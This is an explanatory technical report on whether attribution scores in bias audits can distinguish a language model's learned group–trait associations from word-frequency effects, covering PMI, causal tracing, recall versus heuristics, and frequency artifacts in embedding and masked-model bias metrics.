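# Whether attribution scores can separate a language model's learned associations about a group from word-frequency effects

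## The question and the quantities involved

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting words in very large collections of text. Along with grammar and facts, they learn associations between social groups and traits. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he", which might come to associate professors only with male pronouns. People who audit models for bias look for these associations. One of their tools is the attribution score, a number for how much some part of the input or of the model contributed to a prediction.

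A high attribution score that seems to tie a group to laziness may reflect what the training text says about that group, or only how common the words are. Group words, which name a nationality, a religion or a gender, differ greatly in how often they occur, and so do words for traits. Models tend to give common words more probability whatever the subject. How well attribution scores can separate the two explanations depends on a handful of quantities, most of them simple.

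### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model takes in text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. A rare name often breaks into several tokens, and its probability is then the product of each token's probability given the context and any earlier tokens in the name.

The network first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit, and it can be any real number. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For a word w with logit u(w) in a context c:

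p(w | c) = exp(u(w)) / (sum of exp(u(v)) over every word v in the vocabulary)

Jurafsky and Martin's *Large Language Models* (2026), a chapter from an earlier draft of the textbook, gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

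The log-probability of a word is the natural logarithm of its probability, here −0.81 for "all" and −1.11 for "the". These differ by 0.3, as do the two words' logits. The two differences are always equal because taking the logarithm of a softmax subtracts the same number from every logit. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four logits would leave every probability unchanged.

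Models of the BERT family fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. They are older and much smaller than today's chatbots but still common in research on bias. Jurafsky and Martin's *Masked Language Models* (2026) explains that training picks 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and has the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. In the last step, the model again computes logits and applies softmax, so the same quantities apply to a masked word as to a next word.

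Training makes a language model's predictions depend on word frequency. For each word in the training text, the penalty is the negative log of the probability the model gave that word. If context carried no information, the average penalty would be lowest when the model gave each word a probability equal to its share of the training text. Because context does carry information, the model's probabilities move away from those shares as far as the context justifies.

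The prior of a word is the probability a model gives it before seeing the informative part of the context. For example, in the template "People from X are ___", an auditor might estimate the prior for "lazy" by removing "from X" and measuring the probability of "lazy" after "People are". The auditor has to choose which part of the context counts as informative, so the same word can have a different prior in each template. A frequency effect is a difference in scores that arises because some words are more common than others, regardless of their meaning.

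### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

Co-occurrence is measured by counting how often two words appear near each other in text, which can mean in the same sentence or within a few words. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) used a window of five words. In 44 million words of news text from 1988, "man" came before "woman" 256 times and after it 56 times. Church and Hanks attributed this and several other asymmetries to causes ranging from sexism to syntax.

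Raw counts favour common words, which meet everything more often. Church and Hanks therefore compared the count with what chance would produce, using a measure now known as pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = ln( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ) = ln( p(y | x) / p(y) )

Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding both words together, and p(x) · p(y) is what that probability would be if the words ignored each other. PMI is zero when the pair occurs as often as chance predicts, positive when it occurs more often and negative when less. The second form of the equation is the useful one for language models, since it gives the rise in the log-probability of y once x is known to be present. (Many authors use logarithms to base 2, which gives the answer in bits. One unit of natural logarithm is about 1.44 bits.)

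PMI can describe a training text or a model's output, and these are separate measurements. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) computes PMI between a gender and the words that models generated. According to the paper, "successful" and "intelligent" would have a PMI of about zero with every gender in an unbiased world.

To see what the correction achieves and where it goes wrong, suppose a model's training text has a million sentences. "Lazy" appears in 1,000 of them, the word for group A in 10,000, and the word for group B in 100.

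| | Sentences with the group word | Of these, with "lazy" | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Group B | 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 |

"Lazy" appears in ten sentences about group A and two about group B, so A ranks first by raw count. B ranks first by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which adjusts for how often each group is mentioned. "Lazy" appears in one of every fifty sentences about B and one of every thousand about A, which is exactly its rate in the whole corpus.

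But B's figure is based on two sentences. If the words were distributed at random, B would appear with "lazy" at least twice in about 0.5% of such corpora. That is fairly strong evidence for an auditor who chose this pair in advance, but one who screens a thousand pairs with similar counts should expect about five such results by chance. Church and Hanks called their measure unstable at small counts and ignored every pair they had seen five times or fewer, a rule that would exclude this pair.

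Rarity also limits the PMI values B can have. Counts are whole numbers, so with an expected count of 0.1, B's lowest finite PMI is ln 10, or about 2.3, which takes only one shared sentence. With no shared sentences, the PMI is minus infinity, even though chance alone would produce that result about 90% of the time. The PMI of a group this rare can't fall near zero, the value for an average link, so the group appears either strongly linked to a trait or not linked at all.

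PMI would still be biased towards rare words even if more text fixed the shortage of counts. Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, keeps the strength of an association constant, as measured by its odds ratio, which is the odds of meeting one word when the other is present divided by the odds when it is absent. With an odds ratio of 16, PMI rises from 0.68 to 3.96 bits as each word's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001. This happens even without sampling error, because a rare word's probability can rise further above its base rate.

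Several adjustments partly correct this problem. The textbook's appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* suggests adding a small constant to every count, or raising the counts of context words to the power 0.75 before computing their probabilities, which makes rare words look slightly less rare. Williams describes a more principled method from drug-safety monitoring, where analysts have the same trouble with rare side effects. It assumes that most pairs have a PMI near zero and departs from that assumption only when the counts are substantial. A simple version adds one to both the observed and the expected count. A's ratio stays at 1, while B's drops from 20 to 3/1.1, or about 2.7, and its PMI drops from 3.0 to 1.0. B still scores higher than A, but the smaller gap better reflects that B's score rests on two sentences.

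### Which contrast matters

The main question is whether a link is specific to a group or would appear for any equally common word. This differs from asking whether the link is a "learned association" or "mere co-occurrence", because learned associations come from co-occurrence too. A model links professors with "he" because the words often appeared together, and it learns that roses are flowers in much the same way.

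*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini and Fernandez Slezak, 2023) also argues that a bias metric should depend on which words occur together and not on how common each one is. The paper tests metrics built on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words by their typical neighbours. With two widely used kinds of embedding, the metrics tended to show male bias in frequent words. They still did so after the words of the corpus were shuffled at random, which keeps every word's frequency but removes the associations.

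For a language model, the distinction takes the form of a sum. The log-probability of a word in context is its prior, plus a shift shared by comparable words, plus a shift specific to that word:

ln p(w | c) = ln p₀(w) + s(c) + d(w, c)

The first term is the logarithm of the prior. The second, s(c), is the average change in log-probability that the context causes in a control vocabulary, a set of words that match w in frequency and form but lack the association being tested. The third, d(w, c), is the remainder. The equation holds by construction, but a poor choice of control words can make it useless.

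Suppose a model has learned the invented corpus perfectly. Its prior for "lazy" is 0.001, and a mention of group B raises the probability to 0.02, a factor of 20. Suppose also that sentences about B mostly describe people's characters, so that "tidy", "shy" and other adjectives about as common as "lazy" become five times more likely. The shared shift is then ln 5, or 1.61, and the specific shift is ln 4, or 1.39. PMI would be 3.0, the sum of the two, because it corrects only for the prior. If the other adjectives had also become 20 times more likely, the specific shift would be zero, and the model would have learned only that sentences about B contain adjectives.

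The prior matters just as much when the model predicts the group word. In the same corpus, a sentence containing "lazy" mentions A 1% of the time and B 0.2% of the time, so A looks five times as likely as B. But A is a hundred times as likely as B across the whole corpus, so "lazy" has shifted the odds twentyfold towards B. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) looks for words that trigger bias by measuring how far each one skews a model's predictions towards particular groups. Without a correction for priors, this skew can mislead badly. In the invented corpus, a word unrelated to either group would leave the odds at 100 to 1 and so rank as a stronger trigger than "lazy", which lowers them to 5 to 1.

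A group-specific association is the part of a link between a group and a trait that remains after both subtractions, which remove priors and shared shifts. Isolating this part does not establish where the link came from. It may be a recalled association, which the model learned from training text that stated or implied it about that group. It may also be a generated association, which the model produces although its training text does not support it for that group, perhaps by carrying over something it learned about a neighbouring people. The value of d(w, c) could be identical in the two cases. The counts are not enough to distinguish them either, since one of the two sentences that mention B and "lazy" might be calling the stereotype a slander.

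### What an attribution score adds

An attribution score measures how much an input word, or an internal part of a model such as a neuron or a layer, contributed to an output. Some methods remove the word or part and record the change in the output, while others, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, add up or average many smaller comparisons. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on these methods, lists bias detection among their uses but warns that a high score does not prove a word was necessary for the output. Detecting bias is also difficult because an output such as ln p(w | c) contains all three terms of the sum above, and a single score does not show which of them it came from.

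*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) applied integrated gradients, an attribution method, to four models of the BERT family. It picked out an average of 1.2 to 2.5 neurons per biased relation, compared with 5 to 88 for a simpler method based on activations, and concludes that bias sits in small clusters of neurons. Someone who wants a fairer model might therefore switch those neurons off. But if the neurons respond to how common a group's name is, switching them off could damage the model's handling of the name and leave the stereotype in place.

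*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies a related method across languages. The bias neurons it finds for English are distributed across the layers much like bias neurons in general, while those for Filipino match that distribution least. The paper concludes that models process stereotypes through different mechanisms in well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. Word frequency could also explain this pattern, because poorly resourced languages have little training text and their words are therefore rare in the training data.

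An auditor needs to know which case holds because each calls for a different repair. If the effect is purely one of frequency, the measurement needs fixing. A recalled association is a reason to search the training text for the passages the model learned it from, and to remove or counterbalance them before training the next model. That search would be largely wasted on a generated association, because the training text contains no such claim about the group.

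## What it means for a model to recall an association

A language model's output alone rarely shows whether the model recalled an association from its training text. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may give the same answer for anyone with a Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to argue that earlier researchers were too quick to treat correct answers as recall.

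### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

Saynova and colleagues sort completions into four scenarios. In exact fact recall, the model has memorised the fact and retrieves it. In heuristics recall, it relies on a shallow cue such as the form of a name. In guesswork, it gives an answer of the right kind without a firm basis. In generic language modelling, it continues ordinary text where the next word isn't a fact.

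The researchers first sorted completions by whether they fit the question. A model that continues "was born in" with "the" isn't completing a fact, because "the" can't be a birthplace. They then sorted by confidence, which they measured as stability under paraphrase. To count as confident, an answer had to be among the model's three most likely predictions for at least five wordings of the same query, such as "X was born in" and "X is originally from". An answer that appeared for only one wording counted as a guess.

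The last criterion is whether a heuristic could explain the answer. One filter flags answers that overlap with the subject's name. Another asks the model where the name is common and flags the answer if it appears there too. A third replaces the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and flags any answer that is still among the ten likeliest. Because filters like these miss some cues, the researchers also controlled how much the model could have read about each subject. For heuristics recall they invented the subjects. For exact recall they chose subjects whose Wikipedia pages drew a fair amount of traffic, and they kept only correct answers. These examples come from GPT-2 XL:

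| Scenario | Prompt | Completion | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore | Correct, stable over seven wordings, no cue found |
| Heuristics recall | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of | Ukraine | Invented person, cue in the name |
| Heuristics recall | Balo Windhair has a citizenship of | Canada | Invented person, cue in the rest of the prompt |
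| Guesswork | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia | Appears for one wording only (the answer is Berlin) |
| Generic language modelling | Nara also enjoyed success in | the | Not a fact |

The researchers built separate collections for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, since models may differ in which facts they have memorised and which they guess. They also checked 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL from CounterFact, a dataset used in earlier studies of recall. A heuristic could explain 510 of them, and about 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have plausibly memorised the fact.

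### What causal tracing finds in each scenario

Causal tracing estimates which internal activations a completion depends on. It runs the model three times. The clean run records every activation and the probability of the answer. The corrupted run adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, which usually makes the answer less likely. The restored run keeps the noise but puts one clean activation back, at one token and one layer, to see how much of the lost probability returns:

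normalised indirect effect = (p restored − p corrupted) / (p clean − p corrupted)

If the noise cuts the probability from 0.60 to 0.10 and one restored activation brings it back to 0.35, the effect is 0.5.

Saynova and colleagues looked mainly at the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. For exact recall, the effect peaked in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Earlier researchers had interpreted this peak as the place where a model retrieves stored information about a subject. For generic language modelling and guesswork, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. Heuristics recall had no decisive location, though the subject's name mattered more than in generic text. The two Llama models gave similar results.

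The mid-layer peak reappeared when the researchers pooled 330 recalled facts, 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses. Anyone who saw only that average would conclude that the model was recalling facts, although two-thirds of the sample were heuristic answers or guesses. Bias audits carry the same risk because they also average over many sentences.

A second experiment blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name. This cut the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. A small classifier given only the tracing results identified the scenario correctly in 72% to 78% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it misclassified about a fifth of the exact recalls as heuristics. These results show that the scenarios differ on average, but the classifier makes too many errors to determine where a single association came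 from.

The scenarios also differ in word frequency. The subjects in the recall set are well known, those in the guesswork set are obscure, and those in the heuristics set don't exist. The mid-layer peak could therefore be partly due to the familiarity of the names. A fairer comparison would include well-known subjects about whom the model has to guess. The answer's probability also matters, since the last token of the prompt had larger effects among low-probability completions.

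### Co-occurrence and facts a model can use

Even a model that learned a link from a direct statement may have learned little more than which words go together. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning models (training them further) on a small amount of new text about 20 invented countries, their capitals and an animal each capital was famous for.

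One version of the text, called Narrative, stated each fact in ten ways, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other, called Referencing, avoided linking the two names directly. One passage might say that Copperton is coloured green, that three other cities have other colours, and that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. Other passages posed the fact as a multiple-choice question and gave only the letter of the answer. Andoria then appears with wrong cities as often as with the right one, so counting which words appear together doesn't reveal the capital.

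Zhang and colleagues compared the models using two ratios. The comparison ratio is the probability of the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is", divided by that of a random city. The negation ratio divides the same probability by the right city's probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". After Narrative training, the comparison ratio was high but the negation ratio stayed close to 1, so the models favoured the right city, Copperton, whether the sentence affirmed or denied the fact. After Referencing training, both ratios were high.

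The reasoning tests showed a similar split. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Reversed question ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparing two cities' animals | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two facts in sequence ("Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?") | 38.8 | 92.5 |

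Llama 3 70B did no better on the two-fact questions after Narrative training, at 35%. Referencing training led to a higher score on a multiple-choice test, 98.8% to 58.2%, but according to the paper's appendix, this score is meaningless if the training text used the same format.

Zhang and colleagues returned the model's weights to their values before fine-tuning, layer by layer, to find which layers stored what it had learned. After Narrative training, performance on direct questions depended mostly on changes in the middle layers. After Referencing training, it depended on changes in the lowest third. Multiple-choice performance depended on the lowest third after either kind of training. The paper concludes that the middle layers store co-occurrence and the lower layers store usable facts.

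This seems to conflict with the tracing results, in which the middle layers indicated exact recall, but the two methods measure different things. Causal tracing restores activations in a finished model, while the layer experiment undoes recent changes to the weights. Where the model stores what it learns also depends on how it was trained. When the researchers fine-tuned only the lowest third of the layers, the two-fact score rose only from 38.8% to 40.5%, and they suggest that the model had learned the co-occurrences there instead. A high attribution score in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence for either kind of learning.

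The experiment covered only fine-tuning on 40 invented facts. In pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from most of its text, common facts appear in far more varied forms, so the division between layers may not hold there.

For bias, both kinds of learning count as recall as long as the text stated the link about that group, but they differ in how the model can use the link. A stereotype learned as co-occurrence might appear even in sentences that deny it, as "Copperton" did after "is not", and play little part in the model's reasoning.

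### Four cases about groups

Suppose a model completes four sentences about groups. "The Huguenots fled from" gets "France", a historical fact. "Germans are" gets "punctual", a stereotype that appears often in the training text. "Liechtensteiners are" also gets "punctual", although the training text never contains that description of them. "Nauruans are" gets "tall", but gets "quiet" when the prompt is reworded.

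| Group | Is there a correct answer? | Stable under paraphrase? | Did the text say it of this group? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huguenots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recalled |
| Germans | No | Yes | Yes | Recalled |
| Liechtensteiners | No | Yes | No | Generated |
| Nauruans | No | No | No | A guess |

The Huguenot example works like Thomas Ong's citizenship. The association between Germans and punctuality counts as recalled whether or not Germans are punctual, because the definition concerns the training text rather than the world. That text must make a claim about the group. *GeniL* (2024), a multilingual dataset for detecting generalising language, treats broad statements about groups as a separate category. "The German train was punctual" contains both words but doesn't generalise about Germans, so a co-occurrence count would overstate how often the text claims that Germans are punctual.

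The Liechtenstein case is the hardest because the model can behave exactly as it does in the German case. Models do carry links over in this way. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on made-up people. In one version, everyone had a country, and a fifth of the people also had a programming language that always went with that country. The models then had to predict the language for everyone else. A model ranking the five languages at random would give the right one an average rank of 2, counting from zero. Across four arbitrary pairings of this kind, 17 of the 20 average ranks were better than that, even though the models saw only a handful of examples per pairing.

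Those experiments concerned individuals and fine-tuning, so applying them to nationalities is an extrapolation. But a shared language could link Liechtensteiners to Germans much as a shared country linked the invented people. The filters for heuristics might not catch a stereotype carried over this way. Saynova and colleagues found that no filter had flagged 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects. Some placed a "Nina Schopenhauer" in philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Telling a carried-over stereotype from a recalled one requires evidence from the training documents.

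### When there is no correct answer

Exact fact recall required a correct answer, and a stereotype doesn't have one. This is a serious objection to using the same criteria for stereotypes. A model choosing among some two hundred countries rarely names the right one by luck, so a correct answer suggests that it learned the fact. An answer like "punctual" can't be marked correct, so it doesn't provide the same evidence that the model learned an association with the group.

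"Germans are punctual" doesn't specify how many Germans it covers, so it is unclear what claim an auditor would check. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) examined how models interpret sentences of this kind, using Mistral 7B for the part on stereotypes. The implied quantity was mostly "all" for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. A single exception makes a claim about "all" members of a group false, while a claim about "most" of them could be true despite many exceptions.

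The labels in bias benchmarks record which answer fits a stereotype, not whether a model has learned the association. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes the options in BBQ as stereotyped, unstereotyped or unknown, and those in StereoSet as stereotype, antistereotype or unrelated. BBQ also has a correct option for each question, but it depends on the passage supplied. If a passage says only that a janitor and a scientist were talking, the correct answer to "Who failed classes at school?" is "unknown". A model can answer correctly and still associate janitors with failure. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stories written by 23 models, reports that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ and warns that such models may still express biases when they write freely.

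*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a criterion based on accuracy in its attribution score. For questions from a multilingual version of BBQ, it measures how each layer affects the margin between the correct option and its strongest competitor, which need not be the stereotyped option. A layer could therefore score highly because it helps the model read the passage, regardless of what it contributes to the stereotype.

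For social associations, an auditor can check agreement with the training text instead of correctness. The answer should match the text's descriptions of this group more closely than its descriptions of comparable groups. Several of the other criteria don't require a correct answer, so the auditor can still check that the completion is a trait and that no cue in the wording explains it.

Stability under paraphrase also remains a useful test of recall, provided auditors are careful about what counts as a paraphrase. "Catalans are lovely", "Catalan people are lovely" and "people who are Catalan are lovely" all make the same claim. A translation does too, but *StereoTales* found that harmful associations differed between prompt languages, so a stereotype that disappears in translation may still be one the model recalled from text in the original language. An older survey, *Language Model Behavior*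 (2023), found that bias measurements are sensitive to the prompt and the method in general, so auditors should choose their wordings before they see any results.

The confidence criterion is usable only with a correction. "Canada" was stable for Balo Windhair because the model tends to predict "Canada" after "citizenship of", whoever the subject is. "Friendly" might likewise rank near the top after any nationality. Conversely, naming a group could make a rare word such as "punctual" a hundred times more likely without bringing it into the top three. Replacing the group word with "they" identifies words that rank highly regardless of the group, but using this as a yes-or-no filter also excludes real associations that involve common words. The term d(w, c) avoids both errors by measuring how far a word rises above its prior and above comparable words.

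### Tracing stereotypes inside models

Causal tracing can also work without a correct answer if it compares the probabilities of two sentences. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced the gap in log-probability between a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined". They added noise to the group word and averaged the results over 500 examples from StereoSet. In GPT2-medium, the MLPs in the lower layers had the largest effect on this gap. But they used the absolute size of the gap, so a model that strongly preferred "determined" would look as biased as one that strongly preferred "soft".

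In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the sign of the gap when they traced stereotypes about gender, race and profession in small models from four families. Restoring the group word's activation had nearly its largest effect at the first layer, whereas the effect for exact recall peaks in the middle layers. The noise enters at the input, so restoring the word's whole state one layer later undoes most of the damage in any sentence, stereotyped or not. The first-layer effect therefore doesn't show that models store stereotypes there. Restoring only the earliest MLPs is more informative. This recovered 11% to 14% of the lost preference in OLMo 2 but 58% to 76% in Qwen2.5.

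Neither study separated recalled stereotypes from carried-over ones and guesses before averaging, so their results may have the same pooling problem as the early work on facts. Whether particular neurons store an association is an even narrower question.

Other results from Yahia and colleagues do suggest that recall plays a part. They used PMI to measure how much more strongly each group word was associated with the stereotyped term than with its opposite in a sample of the model's own training text. Where that difference was larger, the models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly, even after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training and consistently positive from step 2,000 onward. However, it was calculated across the whole benchmark, and carried-over stereotypes could contribute to it if similar groups appear near similar words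 in the text.

The training text also does not fully determine which stereotypes a model picks up. Among ten copies of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seeds, the overall score on the benchmark CrowS-Pairs varied by 3.94 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. That category has only 72 sentence pairs. Still, the evidence that a model is recalling an association is weaker if the association appears in only some copies than if it appears in all ten.

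The tracing data also allow a rough estimate of how much of a measured bias depends on the group word. In OLMo 2, the average preference for stereotyped sentences about gender was 0.241 in log-probability per token. Adding noise to the group word reduced it to 0.145, about 60% of its original value. Across the four base models and three kinds of stereotype, between 15% and 71% of the preference remained. Some of it may have remained because the noise didn't fully hide the group or because other words revealed it. The rest is a preference for the stereotyped wording whichever group the sentence names, as a difference in word frequency would produce.

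## How word frequency produces apparent bias

Word frequency can make a bias measure show a stereotype that the text doesn't contain. The clearest evidence is an experiment in which Valentini and Fernandez Slezak shuffled the words of a text. Two measures based on word embeddings still showed male bias in common words, while a third, based on PMI, showed almost none.

### Gender bias in shuffled text

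The embedding measures treat each word's list of numbers as a vector. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The gender bias of a word x is then a difference between two averages:

bias(x) = average cosine between x and the female words − average cosine between x and the male words

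The female words were "female", "woman", "girl", "sister", "she", "her", "hers" and "daughter", and the male words were their counterparts. A positive result means x is more strongly associated with the female words than with the male words. The formula has no term for word frequency.

The vectors came from word2vec's skip-gram method, which adjusts each word's vector until it predicts the word's neighbours well, and from GloVe, which fits the vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts. In pretrained GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In pretrained word2vec vectors, only the 100 or so most common words leaned strongly male.

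This could have been a fact about English, since common words might really keep more male company. To find out, the researchers trained new vectors on the English Wikipedia and on five shuffled copies of it. An accurate measure should find no bias in the copies. These are the average results for the shuffled copies:

| Measure | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors | Strongly male | Female |
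| Word2vec vectors | Strongly male | Slightly male |
| PMI | Slightly male | Slightly male |

With both kinds of vector, the male lean grew with frequency and was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times.

The third measure subtracts one PMI from another, and the frequencies cancel:

bias(x) = PMI(x, female words) − PMI(x, male words) = ln( p(x | female word nearby) / p(x | male word nearby) )

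The frequency of x appears in both PMI values, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The conditional probabilities already account for how often each gender's words occur. In shuffled text, both probabilities equal the overall probability of x, so the expected ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The measured values were close to 0 but not exactly 0. Because the slight male lean also appeared in the shuffled copies, it too must come from the measure and not from Wikipedia's content about men and women.

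### Changing how often "he" occurs

Male words are more common than female ones in Wikipedia, where "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak suggested that this imbalance causes the false bias. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) found that in shuffled text, the vectors of frequent words are similar to one another whatever the words mean. This would explain the false bias, because a frequent word ends up closer to "he" than to the less common "she".

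The similarity develops during training. In shuffled text, every frequent word appears near a broad random sample of the vocabulary. No meaningful contexts distinguish these words, so their vectors end up in the same region. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of method and settings that the researchers tried.

They then tested the effect on bias directly by deleting random sentences that contained "he" from unshuffled Wikipedia. This reduced the count of "he" in steps from 11.8 million to 10,000 and left the count of "she" almost unchanged. Because the deletions were random, "he" still appeared in roughly the same contexts as before.

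The measured bias changed considerably. With GloVe, frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more frequent, and rare words moved towards the rarer one. Once "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle", "new" and "art" all scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". With FastText, which is similar to word2vec but also uses parts of words, every group of words leaned female on average when "he" was rare. With word2vec, the distortion mostly affected frequent words. The researchers found similar patterns for "African" against "European" and for "rich" against "poor", so the problem isn't limited to gender.

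Embeddings of this kind give each word a single vector, whatever the context. Researchers still use them to study bias in collections of text, but they are much simpler than language models, which predict words from context. The shuffling result may not hold for language models.

### Sentence scores in masked language models

Masked language models, which fill in blanks, also have a problem with word frequency. In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) studied it in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. These models date from 2018 and 2019, so the results are old, but many bias audits still use the same benchmarks and scores.

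StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs match a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one that differs in a word or two. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher likelihood, so 50 means no overall preference. StereoSet's likelihood is the average log-probability of the words that differ, given the words the sentences share. This directly favours common words, so "John" may score higher than "Mary" in "___ completed a PhD" only because "John" occurs more often. To avoid this, CrowS-Pairs adds up the log-probabilities of the shared words, given the ones that differ.

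Words for advantaged groups tend to be more common than words for disadvantaged groups. For each of the nine kinds of bias in CrowS-Pairs, Kaneko and Bollegala took four words for advantaged groups and four for disadvantaged groups, and ranked the eight by their frequency in Wikipedia and a large collection of books, with 1 as the most frequent. The words for advantaged groups ranked as more frequent on average in all nine cases. The difference in average rank was largest for nationality and disability (3 against 6) and smallest for religion (4.25 against 4.75). Some individual words are exceptions. For example, "poor" is more common than "rich".

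To see what frequency does by itself, the researchers masked every token in both sentences and had the models predict them all. The models then had no information about the group or the trait, so they couldn't have been linking one to the other. The scores still moved away from 50:

| Model | Stereotype favours the advantaged group's word | Stereotype favours the disadvantaged group's word |
|---|---|---|
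| BERT | 54.1 | 47.4 |
| RoBERTa | 65.1 | 37.1 |
| ALBERT | 55.1 | 45.4 |

In the first kind of pair, such as "He addressed the shareholders as the CEO of the company" and the same sentence with "she", the stereotyped version contains the more common word, so frequency raises the score. In the second kind, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence with "men", the stereotyped version tends to contain the rarer word, so frequency lowers the score. Frequency can therefore exaggerate one stereotype and hide another, and these errors may cancel in an average over both kinds of pair.

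This test is strong evidence against scores like StereoSet's, which include the probability of the differing words, but weaker evidence against the CrowS-Pairs score, which leaves those words out. Kaneko and Bollegala argue that frequency distorts that score too, citing the sentence "Immigrants are only good at positions without a lot of human interaction". BERT's CrowS-Pairs score was −33.84 for this sentence and −31.72 for the version about Americans, so the measure found no stereotype. Kaneko and Bollegala note that "Americans" occurs about 2.2 times as often as "immigrants" in their corpus. But a ratio of 2.2 amounts to a difference of only 0.8 in log-probability, even when the score includes the word itself, so something other than the word's prior must account for most of the 2.1 gap.

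Their alternative gives the model the whole sentence unmasked and measures how well it reproduces every token. This reduced the difference between RoBERTa's two columns from 28 points to 13 and reversed its direction, so that the disadvantaged pairs scored higher. Nobody knows what the true difference should be, so a smaller one doesn't prove that the alternative is more accurate.

Frequency easily becomes a catch-all explanation, as in a more recent survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). The survey compares perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Average perplexity was 6,946 for the term "black" and 686 for an archaic slur, which the survey takes as evidence that word frequency and register (the style of the text) affect the measure. But rarity alone would have produced the opposite result, because rare words are harder to predict. The survey's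 advice to publish frequency statistics next to every perplexity comparison is still sound, because they let readers notice such cases.

### Where a transformer stores word frequency

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The last part of a transformer, the prediction head, turns the final layer's output into logits. In GPT-2, the head rescales this output and adds a fixed vector b, known as a bias. (In this technical sense, a bias is just a constant that a network adds.) It then multiplies the result by the output embedding e(w), the vector that represents word w as a possible prediction. The logit has two parts:

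u(w) = e(w) · h + e(w) · b

Here h is the rescaled output, which depends on the context. The second part is the same in every context, so it gives each word a constant advantage or handicap. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that this constant rises with word frequency in GPT-2 small (rank correlation 0.78).

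When they then removed b, common words became less likely and rare words more likely, so the average prediction moved towards a flat distribution. The table shows how far the model's average prediction is from the word frequencies of its training text, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Model | Distance with b | Distance without b | Perplexity with b | Perplexity without b |
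|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Removing b from BERT roughly doubled the distance, from 0.20 to 0.39 in the smaller version. Weakening b in GPT-2 made its text more varied, but weakening it too much led to more proper nouns, repetition and ungrammatical sentences, especially in the small models.

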